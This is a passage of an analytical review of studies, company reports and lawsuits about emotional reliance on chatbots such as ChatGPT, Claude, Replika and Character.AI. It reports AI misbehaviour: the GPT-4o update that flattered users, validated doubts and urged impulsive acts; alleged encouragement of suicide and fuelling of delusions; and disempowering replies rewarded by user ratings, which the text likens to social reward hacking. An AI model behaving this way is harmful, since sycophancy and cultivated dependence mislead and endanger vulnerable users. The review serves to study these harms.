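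They applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, to make five versions ranging from the most detached (−1) to the most relationship-seeking (+1), with the model's usual behaviour at 0. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, to one of the five versions. Participants talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional or political topics, and to use a chatbot that either could or could not draw on their earlier conversations. Dropout is much less of a worry in this trial than in the OpenAI–MIT trial, because 89% of participants completed the month, compared with 39%.

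After their first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the detached ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and warmed to the detached ones. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful than the detached ones.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. Over the month, people with a relationship-seeking version scored about 6 points higher on separation distress, which the researchers measured by how sad people felt when conversations ended. Their interest in having an AI companion in future was also about 6 points higher. Separation distress rose in every group, but faster with the relationship-seeking versions, and most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Meanwhile, people felt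 less and less understood by it.

Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a gap between liking something and wanting it. Addiction research separates the two because people sometimes keep wanting something that gives them less and less pleasure. The interpretation fits the results, but sadness at the end of a conversation is an indirect measure of wanting, since someone can be sad to finish a good novel without craving another one.

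At the end of the month, the researchers let people choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The relationship-seeking versions as a whole did not attract significantly more goodbyes than the detached ones, although the sociable Laura had drawn more sentimental goodbyes than the businesslike one. The rate was highest for a moderately friendly version but was also raised at the coldest setting, where 15.8% of people felt worse after saying goodbye. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as participants in a separate study were after a single conversation. However, people were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so the month of contact may not explain the whole difference.

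Engagement and attachment both peaked at a setting of about 0.5 and fell at higher settings, where the chatbot was more effusive. The researchers also scored 100 models that companies had released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking had increased. The typical model from 2025 scored about 0.28, closer to the peak than to either extreme. They used GPT-4.1 to score the models, so this comparison depends on how GPT-4.1 rates friendliness.

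### Did four weeks of friendliness do any harm?

The month had no detectable effect on people's general wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues combined scores for depression, anxiety and wellbeing into a measure of emotional health, and scores for loneliness and social contact into a measure of social health. The difference between the relationship-seeking and detached versions was zero on emotional health, with a margin of error of ±0.05 standard deviations, and 0.04 on social health, with a range from −0.02 to 0.10. These null results are much more informative than the OpenAI–MIT trial's because they rule out any sizeable average effect over four weeks. The friendlier chatbots improved people's moods during conversations, but the improvement shrank over the weeks.

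People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But compared with people in another study who had talked to the AI only once, the emotional group was no worse off and the political group was better off. The gap may therefore reflect a benefit from discussing politics rather than harm from confiding in a chatbot, although people were not randomly assigned between these two studies either.

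A few people could still have come to depend on the chatbot even with an average of zero. The researchers sorted participants into four types by how their liking and wanting had changed. One type, with 23% of participants, wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as showing signals of dependency.

That figure is easy to misread. If people were sorted into types by whether their scores rose or fell, random changes alone would have put about a quarter of them in each type. A small change in each score might also be enough to place someone in a type, even if they were far less dependent than the woman who can't settle without ChatGPT.

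The comparison between the versions is more useful, since random drift should affect them all equally. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a detached one, one more will show the dependency pattern. When the conversations are also emotional, the figure is one in 11. The evidence is stronger for the second estimate than for the first, where it is modest because the researchers tested only for an increase, which makes it easier to reach significance.

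In both trials, changing a chatbot's manner for four weeks had little effect on people's overall wellbeing. The steering vector in Kirk's trial increased attachment, while the engaging voice in the OpenAI–MIT trial did not detectably increase it. The difference between Kirk's warmest and coldest versions was probably much larger than the difference between two voices of ChatGPT, and her trial had twice as many participants. The earlier trial could therefore have missed an effect on attachment, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other.

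Kirk's trial also casts doubt on the suggestion in the first version of the OpenAI–MIT paper that personal conversation lowers dependence. People who discussed emotional matters scored almost 9 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew over the month. However, the two studies used different measures. Kirk's measure of reliance includes acting on the chatbot's advice, and a conversation about politics gives people little to act on.

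Access to earlier conversations mostly had no effect on how much participants liked the chatbot or on their wellbeing, although they could tell whether it remembered them. Google DeepMind's researchers had expected an assistant that remembers people to encourage attachment. A month may be too short for shared history to matter, and friendly versions without memory already seemed more personal than detached ones.

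### Trials and surveys of companion chatbots

Neither trial lasted longer than four weeks or compared using a chatbot with using no AI at all. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) made that comparison by randomly assigning 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. An earlier five-week study also had a control group, but asked people in that group to use AI and the internet as usual, so some may have been talking to chatbots anyway.

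Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. But people with a stronger wish for social connection tended to see it as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it had affected their relationships more. The researchers think the wish for connection led people to see Replika as more human, which in turn increased its effect on their relationships. But they randomised who used Replika, not how human it seemed to each person, so this explanation, like the finding on heavy use, relies on correlation. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could also have missed a fairly large effect.

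*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covered a much longer period than the trial. It surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later, which is long enough for friendships to lapse. It concludes that sustained companionship with chatbots predicts lower wellbeing, and that less contact with other people accounts for the link. This is close to what Turkle feared in 2011.

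However, the researchers did not assign anyone to use Character.AI, and 63% of the original participants did not answer the second survey. To adjust for the missing responses, they used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results accordingly. The correction can give misleading results if people dropped out for reasons that the model accounts for poorly, such as a crisis that began after the first survey.

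By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers counted their use as zero. Some may have stopped because their lives had improved, for example because they had made new friends. The results were similar among the 331 who still used chatbots, so the people who stopped don't explain the pattern alone. But changes in their lives could also have affected those who continued. Someone whose friends have moved away may have less company, feel worse and spend more time on Character.AI without the app having caused any of it.

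## Anthropic's analyses of emotional conversations with Claude

In June 2025, three months after OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published their findings, Anthropic reported that emotional conversations with Claude were rare and usually ended slightly more cheerfully than they began. However, it had counted conversations rather than people and had not studied whether anyone was coming to depend on Claude. Its later research came closer to examining dependence, and the results were less reassuring.

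### How Clio works

OpenAI's researchers decided in advance which emotional cues to look for. Anthropic used Clio, a tool that can also reveal uses of Claude that nobody thought to ask about. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the tool's five steps.

1. A language model answers questions about each conversation, such as what its topic is. Each answer is a "facet" of the conversation. Some facets, such as the number of messages, need only a count.
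2. The program turns the written answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts mean similar things. It then sorts them into clusters with k-means, a standard method that assigns each item to the nearest of a set number of centres.
3. A model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
4. The program arranges thousands of clusters under a few dozen broader headings.
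5. Researchers explore the result as a map or a tree.

If the woman who quarrels with her sister asks Claude how to apologise, the model might record that a user wanted to make up with a relative, and the program would group this record with similar ones. The researcher would see only the cluster's size and a title such as "Navigate family conflicts".

Four safeguards keep private details out of the results. The model has instructions to omit them from its answers and from the cluster summaries. The program discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Another model then checks the summaries. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such tools, that model grades each summary from 1 to 5, where 1 means it contains direct identifiers such as names. For Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026),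 a team at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from a set of published clusters and failed.

As with OpenAI's classifiers, this privacy makes mistakes hard to find. The safeguards can also hide rare behaviour, because a pattern among a dozen very reliant users might fall below the minimum size.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the right broad category 94% of the time. This result is little evidence of how accurately Clio judges users' feelings because, as Anthropic later warned, the 2024 tests covered only topics. Anthropic also advised researchers to use fixed categories to estimate how common something is, because the open-ended clusters change from one run to the next. Anthropic did use fixed categories to count emotional conversations, but the count still needed separate validation.

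### From 4.5 million conversations to 131,484

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations from Free and Pro accounts from 6 to 18 April 2025. The company was looking for "affective conversations", personal exchanges in which someone engages directly with Claude because of emotional or psychological needs. This is close to OpenAI's definition of affective use.

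A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, removed conversations whose main purpose was to produce content, such as cover letters, social media posts and short stories. It then assigned the rest to one or more of six categories, or to "other".

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Interpersonal advice | Relationships, communication and social skills |
| Coaching | Personal growth, but not business or technical advice |
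| Psychotherapy or counselling | Help with emotional difficulties and life problems |
| Companionship | Seeking friendship, support or relief from loneliness |
| Romantic roleplay | Acting out affection, dating or a relationship |
| Sexual roleplay | Acting out detailed sexual scenes |

Anthropic counted roleplay only if the user had sent at least four messages, since a shorter exchange is hardly interactive. That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the original sample. Most were interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic and sexual roleplay less than 0.1%. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, so the last figure doesn't measure how many people would want it from a chatbot that allowed it.

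The definition also leaves out some conversations that matter to people. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports a separate check of 116,015 conversations, in which the six categories covered 86% of those that Claude judged emotionally significant. The rest often involved medical information, dreams or poetry, which Anthropic regards as information-seeking. But a man who asks Claude every night whether his headache is a tumour may need reassurance more than information.

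Other conversations probably should not have been counted. Anthropic had instructed the model to ignore work such as writing case summaries for a counselling practice, yet it found that the counselling category included conversations in which people drafted assessment materials and clinical documents.

To check the labels, three people practised on 11 conversations and then labelled 100, all from users who had agreed to share them, for instance by sending feedback. Claude agreed with them 93.9% of the time on what was content creation and 84.3% of the time on the type of conversation. This is decent agreement, since the human raters also found the categories hard to separate, but it can't establish the share of a rare category precisely, so "a few per cent" is a safer summary than 2.9%. If Claude had wrongly labelled 1% of the other 4.3 million conversations as affective, it would have added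 about 43,000, a third of the final total. Any affective conversations it missed would have made the total too low.

### Less pushback and happier endings

Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the companionship, counselling, coaching and advice conversations. Pushback included refusing a request, challenging a user's harsh view of themselves and questioning a harmful assumption. Claude usually pushed back for safety reasons, such as when someone asked for dangerous weight-loss advice or talked about harming themselves.

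The low rate of pushback could mean that people seldom said anything Claude should have challenged, or that Claude let too much pass. Anthropic recognised both possibilities, noting that people may speak more freely without fear of judgement but may also get used to "endless empathy" that no friend could supply. The validation doesn't help much here. Claude and the human raters agreed on pushback 89.8% of the time, but a labeller that always answered "no" would have done about as well if pushback was as rare in the test conversations as in the study.

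Anthropic also measured whether people's mood seemed to change during a conversation. In conversations with at least six messages from the user, it rated the first three and the last three on a five-point scale, converted the ratings to numbers from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), and subtracted the first score from the last. The average change was slightly positive, and the most common result was no change. There was no separate cluster of people whose mood had fallen sharply, which is some evidence that Claude doesn't often worsen people's mood within a single conversation.

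But people tend to open with their problem. If the woman spends her first three messages complaining about her sister (−0.5) and her last three wording a text (0), her score rises by half a point, even if she is still furious. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility in a footnote.

The scale also measures the tone of what people write, whatever the subject. Anthropic instructed the model to rate "I feel such peace thinking about death" as positive. That makes sense for measuring tone, but a suicidal person who went from distress to calm acceptance of dying would count as having improved.

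Even real relief doesn't rule out emotional reliance, since the study would record a comforting chat every evening as a series of successes.

### The same share can mean few users or many

Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations with Claude, and 290 of the 10,000 conversations are affective. Then 2.9% of conversations are affective, but the share of people who have affective conversations depends on how those 290 are distributed among them.

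| Affective conversations per person who has any | People | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 29% |
| 5 | 58 | 5.8% |
| 10 | 29 | 2.9% |

In the first case, more than a quarter of users have confided in Claude once, while in the last, 29 people use it only to confide. Emotional reliance is much more likely in the last case, although it involves the fewest people. The study therefore could not show how many people use AI for companionship, despite headlines such as Tom's Guide's *New study reveals how many people are using AI for companionship*.

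Anthropic checked whether a few heavy users had produced its results. In each category, the sample contained at most 1.15 conversations per user on average. But a random sample includes only a fraction of each person's conversations. If Anthropic had sampled one conversation in fifty, people with ten affective conversations each who appeared in the sample at all would have appeared an average of 1.09 times. The check shows that heavy users didn't dominate the sample, but Anthropic cautions that it doesn't rule them out.

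Anthropic acknowledged that it had not analysed individual users or followed anyone over time, and said this made emotional dependency difficult to study. The study's findings are therefore reassuring only about the tone and frequency of single conversations, not about dependence.

### Tests for people in crisis

Anthropic's December 2025 post about protecting users' wellbeing focused on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. The company had added a classifier that looks for signs of suicidal thinking in active conversations. When the classifier finds them, Claude.ai displays a banner with ways to reach human help. ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation that Anthropic had begun working with by the June study, supplies these resources.

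Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's latest large model, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but did so in only 86% of test scenarios that ran over several turns. The older Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56% of those longer scenarios. Anthropic also had its models continue real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude might have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of cases, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

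Some of those older conversations may not have needed correcting, since Anthropic hadn't selected only bad ones. Still, it saw significant room for improvement and attributed this to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, and found in testing that this could feel excessive. Making a chatbot pleasant to confide in may thus also make it slower to disagree.

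None of these tests measured emotional reliance, so a model could pass them all even if a user who was never in crisis gave up her friends in favor of it.

### Attachment and reliance in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers and their co-authors analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that Claude was undermining people's judgement. They consider someone disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

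All three could happen to the woman. Claude might confirm that her sister is manipulative after hearing only one side. It might persuade her to put protecting herself above family, though family matters more to her. Or it might write a cutting message that she sends unchanged and later regrets.

A transcript rarely shows what someone did afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation could lead to disempowerment. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for each kind of distortion, on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: vulnerability, attachment, reliance, and treating Claude as an authority.

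| Level | Attachment | Reliance and dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Pleasant routines, with a separate sense of self-worth | Habitual checking, or discomfort without the AI |
| Moderate | A strong bond that stands in for other relationships | Distress when the AI is unavailable, and trouble functioning |
| Severe | An identity bound up with the AI | Inability to function without the AI |
| Frequency of severe cases | 1 in 1,200 conversations | 1 in 2,500 conversations |

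The frequencies come from Anthropic's summary of the paper. Both factors differ somewhat from emotional reliance. Some people needed Claude for practical decisions, such as whether to shower or eat first, and a person can need that help without feeling any affection for the chatbot. The woman who can't settle after a bad day without a chatbot would probably count as moderately reliant, and perhaps also as attached.

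Among people with moderate or severe attachment, Claude's most common role was substitute therapist, and romantic partner was also common. Some had given Claude a name and an anniversary date, and kept files so it would "remember" their history. In over half the cases in one severe cluster, users said the relationship was real and not roleplay. Anthropic's earlier figure of less than 0.1% covered only romantic and sexual roleplay, so it would miss people like this, although the companionship category might include them.

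About a quarter of the moderately or severely reliant group had no functioning support from other people. Most had some support, but with gaps, and a few had plenty. As in the Wisconsin study of Replika, isolation was common but did not explain every case.

Sharma and colleagues found disempowerment potential more often where attachment or reliance was stronger. Among conversations that already had such potential, those with strong attachment were more likely to show that a user had acted on a false belief or regretted following Claude's advice. Part of this link may be an artefact. The same model made all the ratings from the same transcript, so a remark such as "you know me better than anyone" might raise several scores.

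Severe distortion of people's beliefs was possible in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rates for values and actions were lower. The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where it was moderate or severe in about 8% of them. Claude seldom pressed its opinions on people, who usually asked for the verdict or script that Claude gave them.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings dropped below average when users appeared to regret what they had done, but stayed high when they had adopted a false belief. The theory of social reward hacking would predict this pattern.

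Sharma and colleagues tested whether training would reward disempowering replies. They had Claude write several replies to each of 360 invented prompts, then picked the one scored highest by a preference model, which scores replies in place of human raters. This changed the rate of disempowering replies little. Anthropic's training signal was therefore less harmful than raw user ratings might have been, but it did little to prevent such replies.

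Disempowerment potential in the rated conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't say why. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or they may have complained less about ordinary mistakes as the models improved, so that emotional conversations made up a larger share of the rated ones.

The severity ratings call for some caution because the check on their accuracy was weak for the cases that matter most. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The researchers also say their rates are not precise estimates. Like the June study, theirs examined each conversation separately, so it could identify someone who said they couldn't live without Claude, but not someone who came back every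 night and never mentioned it.

### What people ask Claude to decide

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of those, or 6%, people asked for guidance about what to do in their own lives.

Guidance included questions about money, careers and health, and only 12% of it concerned relationships, so the higher figure doesn't mean that emotional use had doubled since the June study. Someone who asks whether to refinance a mortgage, for example, is seeking guidance but may have no emotional need.

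Because the filter leaves one conversation per person, it is safer to describe the results in terms of people. The University of Michigan's description of the result as tens of thousands of people is accurate for the sample. But one conversation per person can't show how many users ever ask for guidance. If everyone had ten conversations, each with an independent 6% chance of being about guidance, 46% of users would ask at least once (1 − 0.94¹⁰). If the same people always asked, the figure would stay at 6%.

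Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic used a classifier to check whether Claude spoke frankly, kept its position when challenged and gave only the praise an idea deserved. This measure is more informative than the previous year's pushback rate because it reflects whether Claude's agreement was warranted. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when people argued with it, which they did most in conversations about relationships.

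The company then created artificial conversations about relationships and trained newer models on them. In a test with real conversations that had previously gone wrong, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Other parts of the training also changed, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new data caused the whole improvement. Still, this is a documented case of a usage study leading to a change in a model, and such cases are hard to find for Google's Gemini.

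In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a pilot in which outside researchers designed their own studies with Clio, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. A group at Oxford found that users tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. Warmth may improve users' moods, or cheerful users may elicit warmer replies. Anthropic withheld the answers to another of the group's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading clusters.

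### Why the companies' figures differ

In June 2025 Anthropic wrote that its finding that 2.9% of Claude conversations were emotional aligned with the OpenAI–MIT research. In both studies, emotional conversations were a minority, but OpenAI had mostly studied voice users and searched their conversations for affective cues, so it had no equivalent percentage.

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, published by Chatterji and colleagues in September 2025, provided a closer comparison. It reported that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% concerned games and roleplay.

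| Study | Unit | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2025 | Conversations | Six kinds of affective conversation | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, June 2025 | Conversations | Companionship and roleplay | Under 0.5% |
| Chatterji and colleagues, September 2025 | Messages | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Sharma and colleagues, January 2026 | Conversations | Severe attachment | About 0.08% |
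| Anthropic, April 2026 | Conversations, filtered for unique users | Personal guidance | About 6% |

Counting messages instead of conversations can change the result a great deal. Suppose 3 conversations in 100 are emotional and contain 20 messages each, while the other 97 contain 5 each. The emotional ones then make up 3% of conversations but 11% of messages. If people send more messages when they are upset, the 1.9% of ChatGPT messages would correspond to an even smaller share of its conversations.

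Anthropic's coaching category, however, includes personal growth at work, which OpenAI's topic of relationships and personal reflection may not. A conversation about a career crisis could therefore count toward Anthropic's figure but not OpenAI's.

The products also attract different users. Software development accounted for about 40% of the Claude conversations in the disempowerment study. If programmers doubled their use of Claude, the emotional share would fall even if nobody confided in it any less. The figures can't show whether people are more emotionally reliant on Claude or ChatGPT, and none of them applies to companion chatbots, whose purpose is emotional conversation.

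### Small rates and large numbers

Calling these conversations rare can make the harm sound smaller than it is. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic calculate that if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. At the rates in Anthropic's summary, the same chatbot would have about 83,000 conversations a day showing severe attachment and about 40,000 showing severe reliance.

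One reply is that scale multiplies the benefits too. If emotional conversations help most people who have them, a large number of harmful ones doesn't show that a chatbot does more harm than good. Another reply is that the figure counts conversations rather than people, so 83,000 could come from that many people on a single day or from a much smaller group talking to the chatbot several times. The calculation also applies Claude's rates to an imaginary product with different users, and small errors in a rate this low become large errors in the total.

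These are good reasons not to quote 83,000 as a count of victims. But the word "rare" is still not reassuring, because a company deciding whether to hire clinicians or build a safeguard needs to know how many people need help, and it can't learn that from a percentage of all conversations, including those about code. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time, and it suggests studying users across conversations instead.

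## Lawsuits and the changes in company policy

OpenAI warned about emotional reliance in August 2024 and published a study of it in March 2025, but it didn't add the risk to its standard tests for new models until October 2025. By then the company had withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide were suing it. The lawsuit can't fully explain the new test, because OpenAI had begun the research long before the parents sued and had said earlier in the month they sued that it was working on better tests.

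### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In the first prominent case, Megan Garcia sued the companion chatbot company Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had died by suicide earlier that year. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports her allegation that the company failed to stop him from forming an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot, which caused him to withdraw from his family. She also alleged that the app responded inadequately when he wrote about harming himself. Google said that Character.AI was a separate company whose models it had no part in designing or managing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026).

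The developers asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway largely refused. She was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", according to a report on Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech.

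She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product, which meant its maker could be liable for defects. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the order as limiting this to defects in the app, not "ideas or expressions within the app". Passing a character off as a real person, as Garcia alleged the app did, would be a design defect, while a character's bleak opinion about life would be an expression. The distinction is hard to apply to chatbots, because designing one largely means shaping what it is likely to write. Replika's complaints of loneliness, for example, were both a feature of the app and something the character said.

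The law professor Eric Goldman expected the ruling to encourage more suits, but he warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins of this kind may give plaintiffs false hope. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish that the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death. No court decided that question, because the defendants settled Garcia's case and four others in January 2026. The terms were not public when Duffy reported the settlement.

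In autumn 2025 Character.AI announced that people under 18 could no longer have back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots, and acknowledged "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers use the technology. That wording doesn't mention the lawsuits, but the company was facing several over harm to minors. The change was a substantial concession, because it removed the app's main activity for a whole age group. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026. The company had also struggled to earn revenue, so its collapse isn't good evidence of what litigation alone can do.

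### Raine v. OpenAI and later suits

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that Raine soon began discussing suicidal thoughts with it. After he died at 16, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide and encouraged him, and that OpenAI had put profit ahead of children's safety and failed to warn parents about known dangers.

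OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death and that he had misused it, since its terms of service forbid users from asking for advice about suicide. It said that the complaint quoted his conversations selectively. It also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began when he was 11 and that people he had turned to for help had ignored him. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and said that Adam had used ChatGPT the way it was programmed to act.

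If people did ignore him, that points to causes other than ChatGPT. But he would also have had nobody else to ask, and a bad reply does the most harm to a user in that position. OpenAI also cited another term, in which users agree not to treat the chatbot's output as their only source of facts. That term covers informational overreliance, like the student's wrong date, and has little to do with how a chatbot should respond to a boy in distress.

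Plaintiffs filed seven more suits in California in November 2025, accusing ChatGPT of acting as a "suicide coach". Two other suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions, and blames the deaths on his "relationship" with it. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let that suit continue alongside a state court suit on behalf of his mother's estate. The judge ruled on whether two courts could hear related claims at once, not on what ChatGPT had done.

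State governments have since sued OpenAI as well. Florida filed suit in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states filed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. Most of the alleged harms are physical or could lead to physical harm, such as encouragement of suicide and dangerous medical advice. The states treat dependency mainly as evidence of motive. They allege that ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion show that OpenAI was working to manipulate people and keep them using the product.

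That resembles social reward hacking, which can happen without anyone intending it, but the states accuse OpenAI of acting deliberately. In the same week, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more private suits. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs.

### The update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, five weeks after publishing its study of emotional use, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the mistake.

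OpenAI partly trains ChatGPT by having it write replies, scoring them with several reward signals, and making replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, and Anthropic later found a similar bias among its own users.

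The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because people enjoy an excessively agreeable chatbot in the short term.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but the company admitted that their work was not yet part of its process for releasing models. Using the study's methods might not have been enough. The first 25 classifiers looked for things like pet names and claims of sentience, so a chatbot that merely agreed with everything could have passed.

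OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to consider blocking a release over problems with the model's personality, even when it could not measure them exactly.

### Breaks, parental controls and limits for teenagers

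On 4 August 2025 OpenAI began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions. Its *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) also admits that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The company said ChatGPT would soon help people think through questions like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" instead of giving a straight answer.

The reminder was mild: a message with the question of whether this was a good time for a break, and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". It was aimed at long sessions, so someone who needed twenty minutes of comfort every night might never see it. OpenAI said in the same post that it doesn't judge success by time spent, but does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. But people who can't get through an evening without ChatGPT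 also return daily, so return visits alone don't distinguish usefulness from reliance.

On 26 August 2025, in the same month as the Raine suit, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, a longer account of its safeguards. The company said it had planned to wait until its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to share more at once. The account doesn't name the Raines. In it, OpenAI concedes that the safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might refer someone to a helpline when they first mention suicide, but many messages later give a reply that breaks its own rules. This is a serious fault for people who rely on a chatbot emotionally, since they may well be having the longest conversations.

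OpenAI also announced plans for parental controls and ways to contact a trusted person. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised the parental controls within a month and said the company would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. Thubron attributes several changes to the Raine suit, including a rule that ChatGPT would no longer discuss suicide with under-18s. By January 2026, OpenAI (2026) had introduced, in most markets, software that predicts whether a user is under 18. Because the software will sometimes be wrong, ChatGPT will treat some adults as minors and some minors as adults.

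### Emotional reliance becomes a standard test

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to the baseline safety tests for future models. The announcement, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), also estimates that about 0.15% of active users and 0.03% of messages in a given week showed signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users earlier that year, and 0.15% of them would be 600,000 people.

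To make the estimate, OpenAI wrote a guide that separates healthy use from worrying signs, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Outside experts reviewed the definitions, and an automated system looked for the signs in real conversations. OpenAI calls the guide a taxonomy, but it is closer to a marking scheme than to the lists of harms that DeepMind's researchers had drawn up. It comes closer to measuring emotional reliance than the 25 classifiers did, because its definitions cover what is happening in the rest of a person's life.

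OpenAI warned that such a system must accept some false alarms to find most of the real cases. When a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even if the system is accurate. Suppose that 500 in every million users are attached in this way, and that the system finds 80% of them, or 400. If it also wrongly flags 0.11% of everyone else, or about 1,100 people, it flags about 1,500 in a million altogether. That is 0.15% of users, and nearly three-quarters of them have no such attachment. If the system found 80% of cases with no false alarms, the same 0.15% would mean that 0.19% of users were attached. OpenAI didn't say whether it had corrected for either kind of error.

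Judging by the two percentages, most of what the flagged people write to ChatGPT probably looks ordinary. If they sent as many messages as the average user, about a fifth of their messages would show signs of attachment (0.03 ÷ 0.15). If they sent five times as many, about 4% would.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's figure as evidence that some users have developed, or risk developing, "pathological emotional dependence". But OpenAI had counted only potential signs of heightened attachment, which is a much weaker claim.

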